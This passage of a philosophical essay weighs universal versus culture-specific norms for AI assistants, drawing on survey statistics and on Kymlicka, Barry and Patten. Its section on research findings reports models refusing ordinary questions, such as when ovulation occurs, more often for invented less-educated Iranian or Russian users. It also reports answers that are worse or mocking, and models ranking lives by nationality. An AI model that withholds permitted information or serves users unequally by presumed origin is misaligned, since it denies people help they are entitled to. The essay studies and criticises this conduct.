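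By lawfulness they mean respect for the rule of law, under which rules apply predictably to everyone, rather than obedience to every statute, so an assistant should not help people pay bribes or fabricate evidence. They support this with survey results, including one in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. An assistant that followed such opinions might help users arrange bribes. Some of their other evidence is weaker. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but people can report that a practice is common while strongly disapproving of it.

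Kazeev and Phan want assistants to adapt to local custom above the floor. Language, formality and dietary assumptions can vary, and so can advice about what they call legitimate value trade-offs, where no external benchmark shows one side to be right and neither side requires the assistant to violate the floor. One of their examples is individualism versus collectivism. They say career advice that assumes an individualist outlook is incompetent if the user is a collectivist. They also recommend presenting the range of reasonable views on such questions.

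On this scheme, the assistant may not hide the shelter from the first woman to please the people around her, because Kazeev and Phan define strategic incompleteness of that kind as dishonest. If a law requires the omission, the assistant should read the law as narrowly as possible and, where legal, say that it has left something out. But the assistant could apparently give the two women different advice, since obedience to parents looks like a question of individualism against collectivism. Kazeev and Phan therefore defend a minimum standard that applies to everyone, but not uniform answers.

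Their floor also seems to have a gap. They believe it keeps AI from endorsing caste segregation, which in India includes marriage only within one's caste. But an assistant could advise a woman to marry within her caste without making a false statement, misleading her or breaking the law. If her goal is to please her family, the advice may even be competent. The best reason not to give it is that it ranks people by birth, an objection that a Kantian floor would include but none of the four standards covers.

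*Positive Alignment* also treats safety as a minimum, but argues that many users, communities and institutions should decide which values to add. A parent might buy a set of values for home schooling, or a platform might set norms for the assistants its members use. The paper distinguishes guidance that users have consented to from goals that others impose on them. In the marriage example, if the first woman asks for advice in keeping with her family's traditions, the assistant is following her wishes, and her presumed nationality plays no part. She has not consented if her parents pay for her phone and select the traditional version. Communities can customise assistants with their members' consent only if somebody ensures that those members can refuse.

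The obvious objection to any such floor is that it is cultural too. Accuracy, competence, honesty and the rule of law could be Western Enlightenment values that its defenders have mistaken for universal ones. *Positive Alignment* largely accepts this objection. It says that there is no "view from nowhere" and that many people will find any choice of values unhelpful or even harmful. It proposes spreading authority among many groups and keeping the values open to revision. But it still calls for values compatible with liberty and pluralism, so people who reject those will not find the proposal neutral.

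Kazeev and Phan concede that their floor comes from a tradition but deny that this makes it like other cultural values. We can check accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably. None of these checks involves asking what a population prefers. They argue that attitudes to gender roles or corruption have no such external standard.

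This reply is insufficient because an external standard can make a value easier to measure without showing that everyone has reason to accept it. For example, we can check whether an answer agrees with a religious text without asking what anybody prefers, but that does not make agreement with the text a duty for every assistant.

Their better argument is that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. They compare these to Rawls's primary goods and call this "an objectivity of means, not of ends". This partly solves Miller's measuring problem, because people who rank goods differently may still need the same means. A woman who wants to refuse a marriage has to know that the law allows it, and a woman who intends to obey her parents loses little by finding out. But the assistant cannot use this argument to decide whether a daughter ought to obey,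 since that is a question about ends.

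## Do AI systems treat people differently because of their nationality?

A model might value people from some countries more than others. This would matter if a charity asked it which of two groups to help first. It might also give worse answers to users from some countries, whatever they ask about. Researchers have tested for both, but the most detailed experiments used models from 2024 that companies have since replaced.

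### Trading lives between countries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how much language models value lives in different countries. A model may deny any preference when asked directly, so they inferred its preferences from many small choices. They showed the model two outcomes, such as a number of lives saved in one country and a number saved in another, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models tend to favour one letter.

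The researchers turned these choices into a scale by assuming that the utility of each outcome, meaning how strongly the model favours it, varies around an average in a bell curve. If outcomes x and y have averages μx and μy and variances σx² and σy², then the probability that the model picks x is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time. A program then finds the averages and variances that best fit all the choices.

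For each country, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of saving different numbers of lives, N. On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio between the numbers of lives that give equal utility. Suppose a is 1 for both countries, while b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving ten American lives then has about the same utility as saving one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

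That was roughly the rate they found for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also valued American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

A rate of ten to one could reflect a strong preference for Japanese people, but it could also mean that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices. When a is the same for both countries, the rate depends on the difference in b divided by a. If a were only 0.2, a difference of 0.46 in b would produce a ten-to-one rate. A model that hardly distinguishes between saving 10 people and saving 100 can therefore appear to have a strong preference about nationality even when the difference in b is small.

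Mazeika and colleagues think the choices reflect real values because they are consistent. In a test with 500 varied outcomes, the largest models preferred x to y and y to z but z to x in less than 1 percent of cases. GPT-4o's utilities also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them or relabelled the options. However, the researchers measured this stability by correlation. If a model always ranks saving a child far above receiving a kayak, its utilities can correlate highly across versions of the questions even if small differences between countries appear in only some versions.

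Another problem is that the options are worded as observations about the world. The question is which implied state of the world is better, which is not quite the same as whom to rescue. If we hear that doctors saved ten people from cholera in a country where cholera is rare, we also learn that there may be an outbreak. Someone could prefer to hear about ten rescues elsewhere without thinking that those ten people matter more.

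### What happens when the model can be neutral?

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the same 11 countries, using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The model chose "No preference" every time. When they removed the middle option, some countries again scored higher than others.

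Mazeika and colleagues partly answered this objection. They showed models each pair of outcomes in both orders and found that models without a clear preference often choose the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Each outcome then gets half of the choices across the two orders, which their method records as indifference. A forced choice therefore need not produce a ranking of countries.

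GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives are equal while keeping a slight bias that determines its answer when it has to choose. Similarly, an employer may sincerely say that he has no preference between two equally good applicants, but because he can hire only one, a slight bias may lead him to pick the one with the local name every time.

Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure itself. But their other experiments give reason to distrust exact figures. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for words instead of numbers. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between national populations. GPT-4o seemed to favour some countries when it had to choose, but we should not treat ten to one as a stable ratio.

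These experiments do not show a breach of the equal-service claim, because no user received a worse answer. They do not conflict with the uniformity claim either, because a model could apply the same ranking of nationalities for every user. The Kantian objection to the ranking is that if a hospital used such a model to decide whom to evacuate first, patients' chances would depend on their nationality, which any common floor based on equal dignity should forbid. A luck egalitarian could not defend the ranking as a way of helping poor countries, since Japan is rich.

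There is no sign that OpenAI intended any of this. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another more closely, and suggest this is because developers train them on much of the same text. As a possible remedy, they trained a small Llama model from Meta to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. They based the simulated citizens on American census data. Such an assembly could correct a model's political slant for Americans, but foreigners would have no say if it also decided how much their lives are worth.

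### Invented users from the United States, Iran and China

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) studied whether models serve some users worse than others. They put a short biography of an invented user before each multiple-choice question and compared the model's answers with those it gave without a biography. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's small Llama 3-8B on 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

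The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. One described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described a man from a small town in Texas who had little schooling and liked fishing. A third described Alexei, from a Russian village, who also had little schooling and liked fishing but introduced himself in broken English.

In one experiment, the researchers wrote a pair of biographies for each of two countries, the United States and Iran. The biographies in each pair had nearly the same wording and the same hobbies, and differed only in education. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

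| Biography | Claude, science | Claude, misconceptions | GPT-4, science | GPT-4, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 78.2 | 96.2 | 81.0 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 79.9 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 77.4 | 96.0 | 80.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 79.1 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 80.2 |

Claude performed about equally well for the two educated users, but it gave the less educated Iranian 224 fewer correct science answers per thousand than the less educated American. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama did worse on science with every biography than without one. Its two lowest scores were for the less educated Iranian and the more educated American, so nationality does not explain them.

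The researchers ran another test with highly educated users, adapting real online biographies of doctoral students by changing the names, countries and universities. This time Claude did worse for the Iranians despite their education. On the misconception questions, it scored 78.2 percent without a biography, 75.8 percent for the Iranian man and 72.3 percent for the Iranian woman. It scored 82.2 percent for the Chinese man and 81.0 percent for the Chinese woman, higher than for either American. GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences by country.

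Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that these models underperform for people from outside the United States. That is too general, because only Claude showed a clear effect of country and the Chinese researchers did well. The study also used very few biographies for each country. Asking a thousand questions on behalf of one invented Iranian measures precisely how the model treats that biography, but not how it would treat Iranians who describe themselves differently.

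The refusals are more troubling. Claude refused to answer 10.9 percent of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0 percent for less educated Americans and 3.6 percent when the questions came without a biography. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone, and Llama refused less educated foreigners slightly less often than it refused questions without a biography.

Claude withheld information about nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, drugs, Judaism and the attacks of 11 September 2001 from less educated users from Iran or Russia. When one of these users asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude said the question was unrelated to his life in his village and suggested talking about something else. It answered the same question correctly for other users.

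The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 percent of the refusals they read from Claude to less educated users, but in less than 1 percent of those to highly educated users. Some complete answers were mocking too. Asked how the water cycle ends, Claude told a foreign user with little schooling: "My friend, the water cycle, it never end, always repeating, yes?"

Giving some users fewer correct answers to the same questions breaches the equal-service claim. Refusing to explain ovulation also falls below any floor that guarantees people basic information about health. The answer about the water cycle is correct but disrespects the user, as the rule that made immigrants step off the pavement disrespected them.

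Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people do not normally put a biography before a science question, and that some of their biographies were caricatures. They are more concerned about features such as ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about users across conversations. A user could mention her country once and affect the answers she gets weeks later. The study is evidence that assistants can fail in this way, but all three models it tested are now out of date, and current ones may not have the same problem.

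### Language and the wrong country's rules

Later studies have often varied the language of a question rather than the user's stated nationality. This is closer to ordinary use, because people reveal their language whenever they write. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) generated ten responses from each model to the same questions in several languages and used another language model to grade them. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

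To test whether the grader was prejudiced against Hindi, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored better, even though the grader now read them in Hindi. This makes prejudice an unlikely explanation for the lower Hindi scores, though the test did not cover Swahili or Hebrew.

Giving worse answers in some languages breaches equal service for people who have to use those languages. The disadvantage does not depend directly on nationality, since a Kenyan who writes in English can avoid the worse Swahili answers. But her grandmother, who chose neither her first language nor her country, may speak only Swahili. The results also do not divide simply between Western and non-Western users, because the Chinese answers were among the better ones.

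A well-written answer can still apply the wrong country's law. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examined 2,520 answers to questions that did not name a country and recorded whose rules each answer assumed. The language of the question influenced which rules the models applied. English questions often got answers that were not specific to any country, but when the researchers told the models to give one direct answer, the models picked one country's rules, usually those of a country that matched the language.

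A Chinese-speaking worker in Germany who loses her job might ask an AI assistant in Chinese about unemployment insurance. If the assistant confidently describes China's rules, she may miss a German deadline. A German colleague who asks in German is less likely to have this problem. Guessing the country from the language helps most people but fails migrants, so it breaches equal service. The assistant could avoid this by asking where she lives, as Kazeev and Phan recommend, or by covering several countries' rules.

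Other studies show that models' answers change with a country or language, but not that the answers get worse. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models to judge the difficulty of questions from Brazil's national school exam, the ENEM. Adding one country cue to an otherwise identical prompt shifted the estimates slightly but systematically, and the shifts varied by model and school subject. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that a model's answers about values can shift with the language of the prompt or with a nationality assigned to the model. Such findings could conflict only with the uniformity claim, and only if the shift changes which norms the model applies to its users.

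### Differences that nobody intended

None of these studies found that a developer had told a model to serve Iranians or Swahili speakers worse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect two causes. The training data may contain common prejudices, such as the belief that people who speak English as a second language are less competent. The people who rate a model's answers during training may also reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated.

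Training may also discourage a model from answering when its answer might mislead someone. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Caution about misleading people is a reasonable rule for everyone, but here it seems to have combined with a stereotype and led the model to withhold answers it could give correctly. The effect resembled that of a group-specific norm that nobody had proposed or tried to justify to the people it affected.

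Models also seem to rely on stereotypes when they simulate survey respondents. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports that they draw on assumptions about a country instead of the attitudes of individuals. An assistant that treats its users this way could misjudge anyone who is unusual for their country, even if its assumptions about the country are accurate.

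Cosmopolitans who want equal service therefore need developers to do more than stop writing group-specific norms. Developers also have to test how well the assistant serves users from different countries, which means sorting test users by nationality and language. If the answers in Swahili are worse than those in English, the developer may have to spend more per user on Swahili.

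## How well does nationality predict what a person values?

If an assistant inferred a user's values from her country, its error rate would depend on how much people in the same country differ from one another, compared with how much countries differ.

### Dividing the variation

Suppose three people in each of two countries rate the importance of obeying one's parents on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers are 2, 4 and 6 in the first country, and 4, 6 and 8 in the second. The national averages are 4 and 6, and the overall average is 5.

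Variance is the average squared distance from a mean. Each national average is 1 point from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 1. Inside each country, one person is at the average and the other two are 2 points away from it, so the variance within countries is 8/3, or about 2.7. The two parts add up to the total variance of about 3.7. The share between countries, which researchers call the intraclass correlation, is

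r = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries),

or about 27 percent here. If every country had the same average, r would be 0. If all compatriots gave identical answers but countries differed, r would be 1.

This share depends on the question, the countries in the survey and the people who answer. University students from different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries, so a survey of students can make the countries look more similar than they are.

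### How much variation lies between countries?

Much of this research uses the framework of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared the work-related values of employees in many countries in 1980. His national scores encouraged managers and researchers to treat countries as cultures. But McSweeney points out in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) that Hofstede acknowledged nationality accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variance in individual answers.

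*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and examined four values: individualism, acceptance of unequal power, discomfort with uncertainty, and a preference for competition over care, which Hofstede called masculinity. Between 16 and 21 percent of the variance in these values was between countries, and the rest was within them.

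The researchers analyzed sample averages rather than individual answers. Averaging cancels out many of the differences between people in the same sample, so differences between countries probably account for a smaller share of the variation among individuals. But they also grouped some countries together, such as the Arab countries, which hides differences between those countries.

They found that occupation was often more informative than nationality. Seven occupational groups accounted for about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power. Taras overstates the findings in Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country*, where he claims that he could predict someone's cultural values fairly accurately from their income but would probably get them wrong from their nationality. His study compared groups of people, and occupation accounted for less of the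 variance in masculinity than country did (12.8 against 18.5 percent).

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three surveys that each measured values differently. The largest covered representative samples from 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People across the countries surveyed rated values associated with autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important.

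One possible explanation is that people judge themselves by local standards. A woman who calls herself "not very traditional" may mean only that she is less traditional than her neighbours, which would hide a real difference between countries. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and ruled it out as an explanation of their results.

Conformity was the only kind of value that looked like a good candidate for measuring a shared culture. In Schwartz's classification, it includes obedience and honouring one's parents and elders. The woman whose country expects daughters to obey is therefore asking about a value that nationality may predict unusually well.

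### Questions about sex and religion

An average over all values conceals large differences between topics. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated the share between countries for 243 questions from the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. They then had 20 judges sort many of the questions by topic. The average shares were:

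| Topic | Variance between countries |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Sexuality | 31% |

The World Values Survey includes questions about whether homosexuality and divorce can ever be justified. A user's country predicts their answers to moral questions like these much better than their answers to questions about science. But even on the topics that varied most between countries, answers differed more among people in the same country than between countries.

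The importance of family varied very little from country to country, so both women in the marriage example probably care about their families. They may still disagree about what a daughter owes her parents and who should make the family's decisions.

The choice of countries also affected the results. When the researchers added a European survey, which gave Western countries more weight, the pattern across questions was similar but far from identical (a correlation of 0.60). They also warn that people in different countries may answer differently for reasons other than cultural norms, such as poverty.

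### The case for national cultures

Defenders of national culture look at groups instead of individuals. In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) averaged people's answers within each of 299 regions in 28 countries, then used a statistical procedure to group regions with similar averages. In sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew many of the borders with little regard for existing cultures, the procedure grouped 58 of 64 regions with other regions of their own country. If national culture were unimportant, regions of the same country should often have ended up in different groups.

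Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, objects that regional averages can hide cultural differences. If a country has two ethnic groups with opposite values, and each of its two regions contains equal numbers of both groups, the regions will have the same average and look like a single culture, however much the groups disagree.

He therefore repeated the analysis with ethnic and language groups, using the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries. In the 26 sub-Saharan countries with data on more than one group, 126 of 187 groups (67 percent) clustered with others from their own country. All nine groups in Botswana did, but Zambia's four groups each fell into a different cluster. The comparison with the earlier study isn't exact, because the Afrobarometer mainly covers democracy and government. Still, the results suggest that nationality is a much better guide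 to culture in some countries than in others.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend nations more generally as units for studying culture. They argue that culture is by definition collective, so differences between individuals are the wrong test of it. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that draws people towards a central tendency. When they averaged people's answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation. Ethnicity, language, religion and demographic categories added very little to what nationality explained.

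Nationality can account for most of the variance between town averages even when compatriots differ widely. Suppose the total variance is 100, with 20 between countries, 5 between towns in the same country, and 75 between people in the same town. Nationality then accounts for 20 percent of the variance. If we average 100 people from each town, the 75 shrinks to 0.75 because individual differences mostly cancel out, while the other two parts stay the same. Nationality now accounts for 20 out of 25.75, or 78 percent, although nobody's values have changed.

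Akaliyski and colleagues are right that averages can reveal a national culture that is hard to see in individual answers. A sociologist who wants to compare Japan with Brazil needs those averages. But an assistant usually answers one person at a time, so it cannot average out that person's differences from their compatriots.

### Two strangers from different countries

We can use r to calculate how often a person from the country with the lower average scores higher than a person from the country with the higher average. Suppose again that the total variance is 100 and r is 0.2, so the variance is 20 between countries and 80 within each country.

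If we pick two countries at random, the difference between their averages has a variance of 20 + 20 = 40, so a typical gap is √40, or about 6.3 points. If we then pick one person from each country, the difference between these two people varies around that gap with a variance of 80 + 80 = 160. This gives a standard deviation of about 12.6 points, twice the typical gap between the averages.

If values follow a bell curve in each country, the person from the lower-scoring country has the higher score with probability Φ(−0.5), or about 0.31. As before, Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For any r, the probability is

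Φ(−√(r/(1 − r))).

It would be 0.5 if nationality were useless for predicting who scores higher, and close to 0 if nationality were nearly decisive.

| Share between countries, r | Chance that the person from the lower-scoring country scores higher | Reduction in typical error from knowing the country |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 11% |
| 0.31 (the average for sexuality) | 0.25 | 17% |
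| 0.4 | 0.21 | 23% |

The last column concerns an assistant that has to guess one person's score. If it knows nothing about her, its best guess is the world average, and its typical error is √100, or 10 points. If it knows her country, it can guess the national average, and its typical error is √80, or about 8.9 points. Knowing her country removes only about a tenth of the error.

The same formula applies to a single user from an unusually traditional country. Suppose her country's average is one standard deviation of country averages above the world average. If r is 0.2, she still has a 31 percent chance of being less traditional than the world average. An assistant that assumed all users from her country were more traditional than the world average would be wrong about nearly a third of them.

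Nationality is more informative when countries are further apart. If one country is two standard deviations above the world average and another is two below it, the chance of a reversal at r = 0.2 falls to about 8 percent. Survey answers also do not always follow a bell curve. In some countries, nearly everyone may choose the same end of the scale on a question, so a guess about a random citizen would usually be right.

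But people who ask an assistant for advice are not a random sample of their country, and may be younger, richer or better educated than their compatriots. A woman who asks whether she may refuse a marriage is presumably more likely to have doubts about it than one who never asks. Her question may be better evidence of what she values than her nationality is, and the assistant can get better evidence than either by asking her.

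The national average is more useful for predicting how other people will react to a person than for predicting what that person values. If most people in a woman's country expect daughters to obey, she may face pressure from relatives, neighbours and officials even if she shares none of their beliefs. An assistant can warn her about this pressure without assuming that she agrees with them or that her own parents are typical.

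### Steering models towards national averages

Experiments that try to make models reflect national values usually aim to match a population's average or its distribution of answers. Tao and colleagues' 2024 evaluation compared GPT models with each country's average position on two broad dimensions of values. Even where naming a nationality improved the match, it only brought the models' answers closer to an average that many citizens do not share.

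Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell shifted models' answers just by reordering the options, so an apparent improvement might also depend on the layout of the questions. They found that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others, and that models behaved erratically when told to take a particular cultural perspective. A model that matches a country's answers about religion may therefore not match its views on marriage.

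*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences for answers varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. This is a problem for training because if a model offers someone four versions of the same individualist advice, her choice between them can't show that she would have preferred something more traditional. The researchers therefore generated deliberately different answers for people to compare, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons for the paper's Community Alignment dataset.

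This method can record disagreements between compatriots. A developer who then averages the preferences of each country will lose that information again.

Matching the whole distribution of a country's answers avoids reducing a divided population to its average, but it does not show what an individual believes. Suppose 60 percent of people in a country think a daughter must obey her parents and 40 percent think she may refuse. A model that reproduces this distribution gives the first answer 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. If it has no other information about its users, its answer matches the user's view in only 52 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gave the majority's answer would match the views of 60 percent of users, but it would score worse on the Wasserstein distance that researchers use to measure cultural alignment. Improving a model's score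 on this measure can therefore make its answers match users' views less often.

In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways and found that they often failed to define the target population properly and rarely gave theoretical reasons for their design choices. A developer who promises to match "Indian values", for instance, still has to decide whether to include Indians abroad and how to represent people who reject the majority's view.

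Dönmez and Falenska also distinguish values, which are broad priorities such as equality, from norms, which are expectations about how to behave in a particular role or situation. An assistant could correctly estimate that a woman values her family and still have to guess whether she accepts a norm that lets her parents choose her husband.

### Prediction and moral relevance

These findings give a practical reason not to infer someone's values from her nationality when she could state them, but they do not show that nationality is morally irrelevant. Citizenship may be a poor guide to someone's opinion of courts, but it can still determine whether she has to serve on a jury. Miller's case for special duties to compatriots likewise depends on people's commitments to one another, which two Swedes can have while disagreeing about religion and marriage.

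Better predictions would not make nationality relevant to the assistant's moral verdict either. Suppose 98 percent of women in the first woman's country believed that daughters must obey. The assistant could then guess her opinion confidently, but the guess would not give her a duty to obey or justify withholding information about the shelter. If she belonged to the other 2 percent, she would need that information as much as anyone.

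Inaccuracy is only part of the problem with using nationality to guess what a person values. Taras's results suggest that income or occupation might sometimes predict values better. But an assistant that told poor women to obey their parents and rich women to choose for themselves would be no less objectionable for guessing more accurately.

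## Can the same premise support protection for cultures?

Cosmopolitans argue that culture should not affect what people can claim, because nobody chooses the culture they grow up in. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka used the same premise to argue that members of minority cultures can claim extra protection for those cultures. He set out the argument in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and revised it in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995).

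### Kymlicka on culture as an unchosen disadvantage

Kymlicka argues that individual freedom depends on culture. To choose how to live, a person needs options and some idea of which ones are worthwhile, and her culture provides both. He therefore calls culture a "context of choice". A girl can hope to become a hunter or a judge only if people around her do such things and think them worth doing. Kymlicka values cultures for what they do for individuals, so his view is compatible with Pogge's claim that groups matter only because of their members.

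Governments cannot be neutral between cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiculturalism (2010) explains that a state can refuse to establish a religion, but it has to run its schools in some language. Its public holidays also usually follow the majority's calendar. People born into the majority therefore get a secure culture automatically, while people born into a minority have to use their own resources to maintain theirs or take on the burden of adapting. Kymlicka counts this disadvantage as the kind of bad luck that luck egalitarians want to correct, like being born into a poor family.

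Patten, in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Case for Supporting National Cultures*, divides the argument into three claims:

1. Secure membership in a culture is an important good.
2. Members of some minority cultures have less of this good than members of the majority.
3. This disadvantage justifies intervention to support their cultures.

The third claim relies on Ronald Dworkin's version of egalitarianism, in which people's shares should depend on their ambitions but not on their endowments, such as talents or disabilities. Kymlicka treats a secure culture as part of a person's endowment.

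Kymlicka's remedy is a set of group-differentiated rights, which people have as members of particular groups. Examples include ballots in a minority language, exemptions from dress codes and self-government for indigenous peoples. He gives immigrants weaker rights because they chose to leave their original culture. Callan (2016), in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, judges that the later book cleared up some problems in the original argument but created others. Knight, in *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, points out that immigrants' children never chose to move, so Kymlicka's own premise gives him no reason to offer them less than the children of national minorities.

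### An assistant that suits some users for free

AI companies can't be neutral about culture either, since an assistant has to have some default language and manners. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues that the dominance of English in training data reinforces it as a "universal default" and brings a cultural standpoint with it. The assistant sounds natural to people who share that standpoint, but others may have to check awkward translations or explain that they can't address a father-in-law by his first name. Someone who spends 30 seconds per question on this and asks ten questions a day loses about 30 hours a year.

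The number of people who share a language also matters. Suppose it costs $10 million to make an assistant fluent in a language. If 100 million people speak it, the cost is 10 cents each, but if only 100,000 do, it is $100 each. The smaller group wants the same thing as the larger one, and its members didn't choose to have so few fellow speakers. Kymlicka's argument implies that other people should share the cost.

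A cosmopolitan who accepts the equal-service claim can agree, since the extra spending gives speakers of the smaller language an equally good assistant. The assistant also does not have to guess anyone's nationality, because people show which language they want by writing in it.

### Barry on opportunities and beliefs

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British philosopher Brian Barry rejected Kymlicka's argument. He agreed that disabled people should get special help, but he denied that a culture or religion limits people in the way a disability does. A man who cannot walk has no opportunity to enter a building that has only stairs. A Sikh who wears a turban could put on a crash helmet instead, so Barry thought a helmet law leaves him the same opportunity to ride a motorcycle as everyone else, and his beliefs affect only whether he takes it. Barry held that people in both majorities and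 minorities should bear the consequences of their own beliefs.

Barry also denied that cultures can have rights. In *Liberalism and Membership*, a review of Barry's book, Mitnick reports that Barry allowed that people who share a language may have valid claims, but only because of their interests as individuals. Barry held that justice requires equal opportunities but not equal results for every group. If Sikhs in Britain often work in construction because they prefer it, their small numbers in other professions are not unjust. Similarly, a developer would not have to make its assistant equally popular in every culture.

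David Miller replied that people have an opportunity only if they can take it without excessive burden. Simcha Goldman, an American air force officer and rabbi, wanted to wear a yarmulke on duty, but the dress rules forbade it, and in 1986 the Supreme Court refused him an exemption. He was physically able to take it off, but by Miller's test we also have to ask how great a burden obeying the rule would have been for him.

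Barry had reason to take such costs seriously. Mitnick notes that in an earlier book Barry called religious belief the core of a person's identity and said that nothing else can fill the gap left by suppressing its expression. Yet in *Culture and Equality* he held that justice never requires exemptions for religious practices, and he left decisions about them to democratic votes, which minorities will often lose.

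Barry's contrast with disability does not work well for language. A woman who reads only Swahili cannot use advice in English, however willing she is, so by his own test she lacks an opportunity that English speakers have. A woman who reads English easily has that opportunity, even if she finds the assistant too blunt.

### Expensive tastes and languages people cannot learn

Patten is sympathetic to Kymlicka but thinks his argument has a gap. Suppose a man's upbringing has left him unable to enjoy life without expensive wine and many servants. He did not choose these tastes and cannot get rid of them, but egalitarians such as Rawls and Dworkin would not ask anyone else to pay for them. Or suppose some people love independent films, but their local cinema shows only blockbusters because most of their neighbours prefer those. They did not choose their neighbours' tastes, but they still have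 no claim to a subsidy.

Like the film lovers, the 100,000 speakers of the small language pay more because few people want the same thing. Kymlicka tries to distinguish the two groups by saying that a culture is the context in which people form preferences, not itself a preference. Patten replies that this only restates the claim. He imagines a small culture whose members gradually adopt the beliefs of a big one. At every stage they have some beliefs about what is valuable, so they never lose the context they need to make choices.

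They would lose it if their old beliefs disappeared and nothing replaced them. Patten thinks this may have happened in some indigenous communities, though the effects of cultural loss are hard to separate from those of poverty and mistreatment. He finds the danger far-fetched in Quebec, Scotland and Catalonia.

This makes Kymlicka's argument hard to use against the spread of Western values through AI. Suppose an assistant slowly persuades the members of a small culture to think about family as Americans do. The culture has become less distinctive, but its members can still make meaningful choices. The philosopher Charles Taylor could object to the change itself, because he thinks some cultural goods are valuable in their own right. He defends policies in Quebec that aim to produce future generations of French speakers, but his reason for protecting French does not depend on anyone's bad luck.

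Patten fills the gap with what he calls linguistic incapability. Some people cannot learn the majority's language, or could do so only with great difficulty. If their own language community becomes too small or scattered, they can no longer work, practise their religion or take part in politics in a language they know. Their disadvantage is more like a disability than a taste for champagne. Patten adds that a full justification has to count the burdens on everyone else, since an expensive policy could create a greater inequality than it removes.

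A Kenyan grandmother who speaks only Swahili therefore has a strong claim to a good Swahili assistant, while her bilingual granddaughter has a weaker one if she uses Swahili only because she prefers it. Most claims about manners are also weaker because they rest on preference, though a developer can often satisfy them easily by letting people save their preferred forms of address.

The argument gives little support to a group-specific moral verdict. A woman's belief that daughters should obey their parents doesn't prevent her from doing anything. If the assistant's defaults don't suit her, her disadvantage is that she has to explain her values while other users don't. The developer can reduce this disadvantage by letting her explain them once and making sure the assistant can then give competent advice based on them. The assistant doesn't have to give the same advice to compatriots who never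 asked for it.

### Protection from outsiders and control over members

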